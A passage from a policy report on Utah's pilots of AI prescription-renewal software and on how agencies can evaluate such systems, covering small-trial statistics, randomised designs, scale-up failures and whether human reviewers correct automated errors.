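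About three months after the launch, the office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its doctors and its software above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the software from authorising controlled substances. These findings give less assurance about people who lie to obtain drugs that are not controlled than about honest patients.

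The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases. It has since begun an independent review of the safety data. Fierce Healthcare reported the review seven months into the pilot but gave no findings.

The evidence from before the launch was about diagnosing and treating new complaints, not deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software matched the doctor's main diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 percent. The company's own staff wrote the study. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could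 have gathered some in shadow mode, by comparing its software's decisions with those that doctors were already making.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state's licensing division. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

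The letter dated the agreement to 6 January, when the state announced it, but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier, which left ample time to tell the board. The agreement provided for the "state medical board" to receive the pilot's performance results. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking only for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the message to the board was "you don't have a say in it".

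The heads of Utah's licensing division and AI office replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and prompted many changes. They refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, they added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

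The officials' reason for refusing applies only during the first phase. The office gave the same reason, among others, when it advised against requiring health records in May. Neither document commits the state to reconsider once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, when the board's objection would matter most.

The protest had some effect. The office and the board formed a joint working group, and the May memorandum addressed concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having the software ask about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. Patients on blood thinners would also have to see a doctor around day 90 and twice a year after that. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

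Other groups focused on the later phases. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. The college argued that high agreement with doctors is not enough, and that evaluators should also look for significant problems that the software misses and for worse results among underserved patients.

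### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello of Stanford University thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis instead of outright dismissal. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she points out that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and that renewing prescriptions by email is unpaid work for doctors who already have too much administration. But she also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so patients who renew online may miss preventive care.

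Mello also found it unclear who would be accountable if the software's errors injured patients. The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so a patient would need more than fifty in six months to raise the cap. In its May memorandum, four months after the announcement and seven weeks after Mello's article, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but this would be of little use to a patient if the terms prevented her from making a claim.

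Professional discipline provides even less accountability. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the named doctor might never see the renewal request.

Mello also warns of scope creep: once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement offers some protection, because Doctronic may provide only what its proposal describes and the office must approve any amendment in writing. But an updated version of the software does not have to go back to the first phase. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, the first-phase results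 would describe an earlier, more cautious version. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe, possibly including some of the injectables the company initially excluded.

### Legion, Nolla and the newer pilots

Utah signed its agreement with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported. Legion's software renews a narrower set of drugs, mainly for depression and anxiety, and only for stable patients who have a psychiatrist and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Cases with signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy go to a clinician at once.

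According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, doctors review Legion's first 250 renewals in advance and must agree with more than 98 percent of them before the pilot can proceed. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of more than 99 percent. Doctronic's agreement rate, 91 percent initially and 97 percent after second opinions, would miss the first threshold either way. The comparison is rough because the companies treat different patients and may count disagreements differently. Utah was still able to set a numerical threshold for Legion less than five months after signing an agreement with Doctronic that had none.

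Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the software issues first prescriptions, so it has to assess the patient itself instead of continuing a clinician's treatment. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history, and the software scores their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients notice quickly. A hundred patients without problems would not rule out rarer errors, but a short period of full review is easier to defend for these drugs than for blood thinners.

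Accounts differ on the later stages of Nolla's review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10 percent once a month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* described the final checks as weekly samples. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, put the middle stage at about 500 patients. Fadul also hopes to lower the minimum age from 18 to 13, and the company is exploring birth control, which has different risks from a skin cream.

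Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. These arrangements address two of the complaints about Doctronic's pilot, which the board learned of from the news and for which the company's own doctors supplied the evidence.

HealthDay also reported that Utah had approved pilots from August AI, which would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

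| Pilot | Condition for reducing review | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, then 1,000 more; no pass mark | First phase, seven months in |
| Legion | 250 renewals with over 98% agreement, then 1,000 with over 99% | Agreement signed in March 2026; no results reported |
| Nolla | 100 patients, then about 400 more | Launched in October 2026 with full advance review |
| August AI | Written approval from regulators | Approved by October 2026 |
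| Expect Fitness | Written approval from regulators | Approved by October 2026 |

Doctronic said in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Its twelve months of relief began when the agreement was signed, so they ended in October 2026 unless the office granted the one extension the agreement allows, which can last up to a year.

### Who can call the pilots to account

Doctronic is accountable for the pilot's daily operation. The agreement makes it fully responsible for monitoring the software and requires it to protect the state from claims arising from its work. The officials who granted the exemption are also accountable, because they chose to let renewals begin without prior evidence about them.

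Doctronic reports to the AI office, which negotiated the pilot and so has a stake in its success. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The office reports its findings to the legislature, which can question officials and change the law. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually oversees medical technology, has authorised no AI chatbots and has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

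Outsiders can learn more about Doctronic than US rules on federal pilots would guarantee. They can read the contract, the drug list and a summary of results, and may be able to obtain other documents under Utah's public records law. Patients can complain directly to the office. But until the state publishes the number of cases and its independent review, critics have to rely on percentages from the company's doctors.

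Critics also have no agreed standard for judging those percentages. Doctronic can present 91 percent agreement as a success, and the American College of Physicians can treat the other 9 percent as a reason for caution, because the terms of Doctronic's pilot don't set a passing rate. Legion's terms do, so anyone who obtained its agreement rate could tell whether the pilot had passed.

The office can end the pilot at will, and an injured patient can sue, subject to any of the company's disclaimers that still apply. The licensing board can do neither, and it did not get the suspension it asked for, though it won a say in how the state designs later pilots. Doctronic's agreement still had no minimum level of safety that the software must reach before doctors stop checking its renewals in advance.

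## What a small trial can show about wider use

How much a trial can show about wider use depends on how many cases it contains, how the organisers chose them, and what they compared the results with. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, lets doctors stop checking prescription renewals in advance after 250 patients. A record of 250 renewals without a dangerous error would be limited evidence of safety, because software that made one such error in every 200 renewals, on average, would have a 29 percent chance of producing it.

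### What a clean record rules out

Statisticians can calculate the highest error rate that remains plausible after a trial with no errors. Let p be the probability that any one case goes wrong, and assume that the cases are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely. Each case then goes right with probability 1 − p, and all n cases go right with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, a value of p is implausible if it would produce a clean trial less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

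(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, it is roughly 3/n. To see this, take natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. The last column of the table shows how many errors software at the borderline rate would make in its next 100,000 cases.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Approximation, 3/n | Errors in 100,000 later cases at that rate |
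|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2,950 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | 1,190 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10 |

An agency would need about 30,000 error-free cases, or 120 pilots of 250 cases each, to show that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A small trial therefore cannot show that a catastrophic error is rare enough. For such harms, an agency may also want more than 95 percent confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula gives 99 percent confidence and raises the upper bound on the error rate for 250 cases from 1.2 to 1.8 percent.

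Surgeons have made the same mistake with studies that recorded no serious complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the highest true rate compatible with the results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such study.

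The upper bound on the error rate is a worst case, and the likeliest rate may be far lower. A regulator who knows that officials err in 1 percent of cases might reject software after 250 cases without an error because the bound is 1.2 percent, although nothing in the trial suggests that the software is worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. They recommend combining the trial's results with what is already known, for instance from similar systems, and being "candid" rather than conservative. In a pilot, though, the vendor and its critics may disagree about what is already known, so the organisers would need to publish their starting assumptions.

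The same arithmetic applies to spot checks after a pilot expands. If an error occurs in 1 percent of cases, a random sample of ten has a 9.6 percent chance (1 − 0.99^10) of containing at least one. An agency that checked ten cases every month for a year would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing one. It would need to check 299 cases for a 95 percent chance.

### When the numbers mislead

These calculations treat the cases as independent, but software often makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose 250 renewals come from five clinics, and the software fails only when a clinic leaves kidney tests out of its records. If all fifty renewals from a clinic go right or wrong together, the trial contains five observations instead of 250, and the bound rises to 45 percent.

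A pilot also counts only the errors that someone recognises. If reviewers notice only half of all errors, the upper bound for 250 cases with no detected errors doubles to about 2.4 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. A pilot that stops recording errors after thirty days will miss one that a tenant discovers only when her landlord later takes her to court.

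The bound also holds only for the software version tested and for cases like those in the trial. After a substantial update, the agency can use the old results as a clue to the new version's performance, but it cannot count the old cases towards the bound.

Results for a whole population can hide a much higher error rate in one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the 3/n rule separately to groups defined by age or sex. If only twenty of 250 claimants are over eighty and the trial finds no errors among them, their error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. An agency that wanted the 1.2 percent bound for each of ten groups would need 250 people in each, or 2,500 in all.

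Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an agency tests ten groups for a difference, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one difference that is due to luck. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) advises researchers to decide which groups they will compare, and how, before they collect data. Otherwise a vendor can dismiss an unwelcome result as chance, and a critic can keep comparing groups until one appears. In Amsterdam's trial of a model for checking welfare applications, such comparisons helped decide the project's fate.

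### Old cases and shadow mode

The cheapest test is to run the software on cases that officials have already decided. This harms nobody and can cover far more cases than a live pilot. It is also the right way to look for crude faults, such as treating a single payment of back wages as a monthly salary.

During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency worked with Google to clear a backlog of claims. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model they used, which was trained on past claims and could release a claim from a hold or leave it for an official. The agency tested the model by comparing its predictions with how officials had resolved earlier holds. The head of the unemployment division later said the software had learned the eligibility rules from four million decided claims and "made no mistakes". A state audit projected weekly error rates of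 5.5 to 26.8 percent over the six months of use, and criticised the agency for not monitoring accuracy after the initial test. The agency rejected continuous testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

Testing software on old cases measures how often it agrees with past decisions, some of which were wrong. The cases also come from a skewed selection of people. A benefits office that inspected claimants mainly after calls from neighbours has no reliable information about claimants whose neighbours did not call. If one district's residents made more calls, software trained on the resulting records may treat living there as a sign of fraud, and a test on the same records will count that as accuracy.

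Shadow mode removes some of these weaknesses because it uses current cases. An agency can learn whether live data arrive complete and on time, how many cases the software would flag, and where the software disagrees with officials. An independent reviewer can then examine the disagreements, and should also examine some of the agreements, since the software and the official may have made the same mistake.

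Shadow mode shows less about software that selects firms for inspection. If the software flags a factory that inspectors do not visit, nobody learns whether the factory was breaking the rules. Shadow mode also cannot show how firms would behave once they knew about the software.

### Random inspections before a pilot

In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks* (2024), Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed a way to fill part of that gap. They illustrate the method with an imaginary agency that wants software to find welfare fraud. The agency inspects 100 randomly chosen recipients in the usual way. Afterwards it asks other inspectors which of the 100 they would have chosen, and checks which ones the software would have given a high risk score. It can then count how many offenders each method would have caught or missed, and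 how many innocent people each would have sent for inspection.

The software selects nobody during the exercise, so its errors cannot harm anyone. The agency also learns about people whom neither the software nor the inspectors would have picked, and it can compare the software, the inspectors and random selection on the same people. If the inspectors do no better than random selection, that is a valuable finding about the agency's current practice, whatever it decides about the software.

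A hundred random inspections can estimate how common rule-breaking is, but they give only a rough idea of how much of it the software detects. Vethman and colleagues calculate that if 10 percent of 10,000 recipients are breaking the rules, about fifty random inspections will estimate that share to within 8 percentage points. But fifty inspections would find only about five offenders, and 100 would find about ten. If the software had flagged seven of those ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. An agency could learn more about small groups by inspecting more of their members, but it would then be selecting people for inspection because of their group.

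Vethman and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of random inspections. Inspectors may see them as a waste of time and do them carelessly, which would make cases the software missed look correctly cleared. Managers, who often gain more from quick results, may prefer to go straight to a pilot. The recipients may feel they are under suspicion, and some will doubt that they were chosen at random. The method is safe only if a random inspection does less harm than one based on an inspector's hunch or a risk score. That is plausible for a short check of documents but harder to defend for a search of someone's home.

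### Randomised and staggered introduction

None of these designs shows what happens when officials act on the software's output. To find out, an agency needs a live trial with a comparison group, which Jowell called an impact pilot. Wilder and Zhou warn that flexibility, such as being free to change the software halfway through, makes a first small test useful but usually unsuitable for measuring effects.

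A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide which cases go through the new process. On average, the two groups then differ only in how the agency handled them, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is evidence of the software's effect. Suppose a housing agency splits 2,000 renewals of rent support equally between the groups, and officials working alone wrongly stop support in 5 percent of cases. If the software halved that rate, the trial would have a good chance of detecting the change. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent would require about 6,700 renewals in each group. Somebody independent would have to check which decisions were wrong in both groups.

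Wilder and Zhou want researchers to publicly register a trial's sample size, outcomes and method of analysis before it starts. This stops researchers from measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that improved. Wilder and Zhou also want them to justify their choice of outcome, since projects tend to use whatever a digital platform already records. A benefits office can easily count how quickly it closes cases, but it may close them faster by refusing more people.

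A lottery between individual cases may not work if the same officials handle both groups, because they may apply what they learn from the software to the cases without it. The agency can then assign whole offices by lottery, but it needs many of them, because ten busy offices provide much weaker evidence than thousands of independent cases. Selection software creates a similar difficulty because it allocates a limited number of inspections across a whole region. An agency could divide its inspections at random between the software's list and the inspectors' list and compare the violations found. This would show which list had more offenders, but not whether firms in general had become more law-abiding.

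An agency that plans to introduce the software in every office can do so in stages and choose the order of offices at random. Offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. A staggered introduction is easier to defend to staff and claimants than withholding the software from some offices indefinitely, but the comparison ends when the last office receives it, so the trial may miss effects that take years to appear.

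Without a lottery, agencies often compare results before and after the launch. Suppose a benefits office's error rate was 10 percent three years ago, 8 percent the next year and 6 percent last year, and then 5 percent in the first year with the software. That is below the earlier average of 8 percent, but the rate would have reached 4 percent if it had kept falling by two points a year, so the software may have made things worse. A group that never received the software is a better guide to what would have happened without it, provided that both groups were following similar trends. Medicare's trial in selected states allows this kind of comparison with other states.

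### Comparison with the existing process

Every live trial needs a measure of how well people do the work now. Ho and colleagues recommend taking this measurement before choosing a tool, because the data may point to a different remedy. If most callers to a benefits office want to know the status of their claim, a simple web page may help them more than a chatbot.

Often there is no measure to judge a pilot's results against. No public data show how accurately call centre staff answer questions about unemployment insurance or food benefits, so nobody can tell whether a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is an improvement. Organisations may also not have decided what they want from the software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported that for 35 percent of the AI systems in use, it was unknown whether they met expectations, sometimes because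 nobody had set goals beforehand.

Wisconsin's weekly error rates do not show that the software made fewer errors than officials, even though they were lower than the 29 to 33 percent on a federal measure of the quality of unemployment decisions. The federal figure includes procedural faults, such as an inadequate explanation.

The people who use a new service may also differ from those who used the old one. Ho and colleagues imagine that 15,000 people have a question about benefits each month but only 10,000 telephone. A chatbot might help many of the other 5,000 without reducing the number of calls, so a manager who looked only at the call centre would conclude that the chatbot had failed.

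### Why results fail to carry over

A well-run trial can still be a poor guide to the results of wider use. John List, an economist who studies why promising programmes disappoint when they are expanded, calls the loss of benefit a "voltage drop". Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, trace this risk to the statistical evidence, the people in the trial and the circumstances in which it took place.

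Weak evidence can mislead even when everyone is honest. If twenty agencies each test a useless product, and each accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will report success. Other agencies will hear about that success and not the failures. Repeating a promising trial elsewhere before expanding it is a simple protection. Collins's *Scaling* quotes List recommending it.

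The people and places in a trial are rarely typical, because managers volunteer their best-run offices and enthusiasts come forward first. When Ireland's central bank tested generative AI, it invited all its staff to take part and largely let them choose between a document task and a data task. According to *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), the data task attracted an unusually large share of technical specialists, which may explain why even participants without AI scored well. A trial among such people could understate how much the tool would help less skilled clerks, or overstate how readily they would use it.

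A benefit seen in a small trial can disappear when the wider staff are less willing to use the software. Ho and colleagues report that after Connecticut introduced software in 2021 to prepare food benefit renewals, the average time to a decision rose, although the software generally saved time on the simplest cases. Officials thought poor training had led workers to distrust the software and repeat its work. In Georgia, the cases handled by renewal software had less than a quarter of the error rate of the full sample, but they were mostly simpler to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of how the software would do on harder ones.

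Users may also change how the technology works. Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?* describes a smart thermostat meant to save energy by adjusting the temperature when nobody was home. The savings did not appear when many households had one, and a team including List found that most customers had undone the energy-saving settings. The engineers should have tested the thermostat with the settings customers chose. Similarly, tests of oversight software should include officials who are tired, behind schedule and free to ignore it.

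People under oversight have a strong motive to adapt to it. Once tax advisers learn that software flags round numbers, for example, their clients will stop rounding. A six-month pilot may end before the advice has spread. Random inspections can reveal the change later, because they also reach firms that have learned to keep their risk scores low.

Vendors can change the software faster than officials can evaluate it. In August 2024, Ho and colleagues found that Indiana's unemployment chatbot gave several answers that conflicted with the state's manual. When they tested it again in July 2025 with eleven questions, it got ten right. An update can also make a system worse, so an agency needs a fixed set of test cases to rerun after each change.

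AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, may perform differently when their instructions change. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the quality of one model's work varied with how its task was framed. An agency that tests an agent with specially written instructions should therefore test it again with the instructions the agent will receive in daily work.

Errors in wider use also affect more people and are harder to correct. A small project team can phone everyone whose claim the software has held up, but a national agency cannot. Ho and colleagues cite California, which stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had flagged as potentially fraudulent. About 600,000 of them proved legitimate. At the same rate, a trial with 100 flagged claims would have wrongly stopped about 55 payments, which a few officials could have corrected within days.

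In *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024), List proposes building tests of scale into the first trial. An agency could include an office that did not volunteer, give reviewers the caseload they would have after expansion, and keep difficult cases in the trial. The average result will probably look less impressive, but it will be a better guide to how the oversight would perform in wider use.

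### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that in the United States, testing such systems is a legal duty as well as good management. The Constitution guarantees due process, meaning fair procedure, before the government takes away a person's property, and courts treat benefits that someone already receives as a kind of property. To decide how much procedure is due, courts apply a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of further safeguards in reducing it, and the government's interests, including cost.

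Ho and colleagues conclude that an agency that adopts AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it is probably violating due process. Their argument depends on the risk that people will wrongly lose benefits. Neither the agency nor a judge can weigh that risk if the agency has never measured how often its software errs. Individual appeals do not supply that error rate, because they usually correct one case at a time.

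Courts have not yet imposed such a general duty, and litigation in Michigan shows how hard it is to challenge a system's design in court. The state used software to accuse nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. In the federal case, the claimants could not proceed as a class because their circumstances differed, which left four plaintiffs. The court then granted the agency's supervisors immunity because they had not violated clearly established law. Much of the argument concerned the wording of notices, not whether anyone had tested the software. According to Ho and colleagues, claimants did better in the state courts, which found that using untested automation violated Michigan's constitution.

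The researchers audited states' unemployment insurance chatbots to show how little states know about their own systems. They found chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions of increasing difficulty. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether a person who quit for health reasons might qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three. Georgia had claimed that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

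Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and the researchers asked them eleven harder questions. Mississippi's and Indiana's each answered ten correctly, and South Dakota's answered three. Florida's stated the right rule for minimum earnings but concluded that $7,000 fell short of the $4,500 threshold. A claimant who believed it might never have applied, and courts would probably not hold the state to its chatbot's advice. Eleven questions are too few to rank the states with confidence. If they had been a random sample of what claimants ask, ten correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy between 59 and nearly 100 percent. The audit is stronger evidence that outsiders can find, in an afternoon, serious faults that the states had apparently left in place.

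The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) telephone helpline shows what longer scrutiny can achieve. The federal tax agency opened the line in 1974, and four years later a congressional committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, to check whether callers got through and received correct answers. The first audit put accuracy at about 87 percent. Later audits used better questions and samples, and in 1987 the GAO found that 38 percent of answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed the GAO's methods and in 1988 built its own test-call system, which the GAO validated the next year. By 2023 the IRS reported that just over 90 percent of its answers on tax law were correct.

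By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, but this improvement meant that fewer callers were getting through. The agency was planning for nearly three in ten callers who wanted to speak to staff to fail to reach anyone. If it had measured only accuracy, the helpline would have looked like a complete success.

The IRS also tested automation on its helpline, where in 1989 it piloted an "expert system" that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. The GAO objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all, so nobody could say what had caused the improvement. OMB then refused to fund further automation until the agency had done more testing. In this case, an outside auditor obtained the facts and judged the trial's design, and the body that controlled the money imposed a consequence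 before the IRS expanded automation.

Such scrutiny takes money and time, and the delay can hurt the people the scrutiny is meant to protect. Missouri did not automate its food benefit interviews, and it had so few staff that applicants lost benefits because they could not get one. A federal court ordered monitoring of the state's performance. If every new tool required a long evaluation first, agencies might keep bad manual systems that nobody has evaluated either. Ho and colleagues take this uneven standard seriously, since most state call centres do not measure their own accuracy. Courts have also been wary of prescribing methods. One appeals court struck down a federal rule requiring two randomised trials to support health claims in advertising, though it accepted that regulators could require one.

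They propose matching the evaluation to the risk. Software that digitises forms may need only an accuracy test and occasional spot checks, whereas software that decides claims may need a field experiment and continuous review. An agency that hasn't measured how well people do the task could do so during the trial. They would also exempt small pilots from full advance testing, but only if the agency monitors the results and has robust fallback procedures in case the software fails. OMB's exemption for federal pilots requires monitoring and human review only where the agency considers them practicable.

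## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Many pilots rely on a person who can overrule the software. In the rent support example, the official confirmed a wrong recommendation without opening the file, so the review did not work as a check. Researchers have tested how often reviewers fail in this way and what helps them do better.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a machine's errors, a reviewer needs information that does not come from its recommendation. An official who sees only "income above the limit" would need the payslips to discover that the software mistook back wages for a salary. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a US child welfare agency where call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool miscalculated some of the scores, but the workers could still read each family's correct history in the agency's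 records and were free to contradict the score. This reduced the effect of the errors, according to the paper.

The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, and the authority to change the decision. An agency can easily grant that authority, but the reviewer may not use it if disagreeing is risky. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice has no excuse if the defendant commits another crime. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the advice.

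Outside pressure can also make reviewers more likely to follow the machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

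### Review before action, afterwards and on appeal

Human review can stop an error from reaching anyone only if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to sign each refusal first. But every case that needs approval has to wait for a person, so a growing queue pressures reviewers to hurry.

Reviewing decisions after they take effect avoids a queue and lets an agency check only a sample, but it suits only decisions that the agency can still reverse in time.

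Review on appeal reaches only the people who ask for it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Review on appeal also gives the agency a one-sided picture of its errors, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

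### A simple model of review

Suppose the software recommends either continuing or stopping support, and let p be the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let c, the catch rate, be the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The errors that get past her then make up p(1 − c) of all decisions. She will also change some recommendations that were right. If w is the share of correct recommendations that she changes, the total error rate is

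p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w.

Review improves accuracy only if reviewers remove more errors than they add. This becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to change wrongly. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct recommendations would cut a 5 percent error rate to about 3 percent. If the software were wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to about 1.4 percent.

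The catch rate will probably change as the workload grows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when under mental strain. The table shows what this could mean for software that is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 renewals. The catch rates are invented, and the official wrongly changes 1 percent of correct recommendations whatever her catch rate. She has 24 minutes for each renewal if she handles 20 in an eight-hour day, and three minutes if she handles 160.

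| Renewals a day | Catch rate | Software errors remaining per 1,000 | Errors she adds per 1,000 | Total errors per 1,000 | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 95.1% |
| 40 | 60% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 96.1% |
| 80 | 30% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 | 97.6% |
| 160 | 10% | 45 | 9.5 | 54.5 | 98.6% |

At 160 renewals a day, the official and the software together make more errors than the software would make alone. Yet she agrees with the software most often at this workload, because she notices so little. Of the four workloads, only this one would produce the agreement rate of over 98 percent that Utah required of Legion's software.

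A good system can produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish it from a bad one. If software is wrong in 1 percent of cases, and a careful official catches 90 percent of its errors and wrongly changes 0.5 percent of its correct recommendations, she will also agree with it 98.6 percent of the time. Together they would make about six errors per 1,000 renewals, whereas the overworked official and the worse software would make about 55.

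### Automation bias

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should not, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An official who stops a tenant's support on bad advice makes an error of commission. An inspector who never looks at a dangerous factory because the software ranked it low makes an error of omission, which is harder to detect because it leaves no decision to review.

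The strength of automation bias in an experiment depends on who takes part and what task they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

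More recent experiments with professionals have nevertheless found large effects. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53 and 100 percent.

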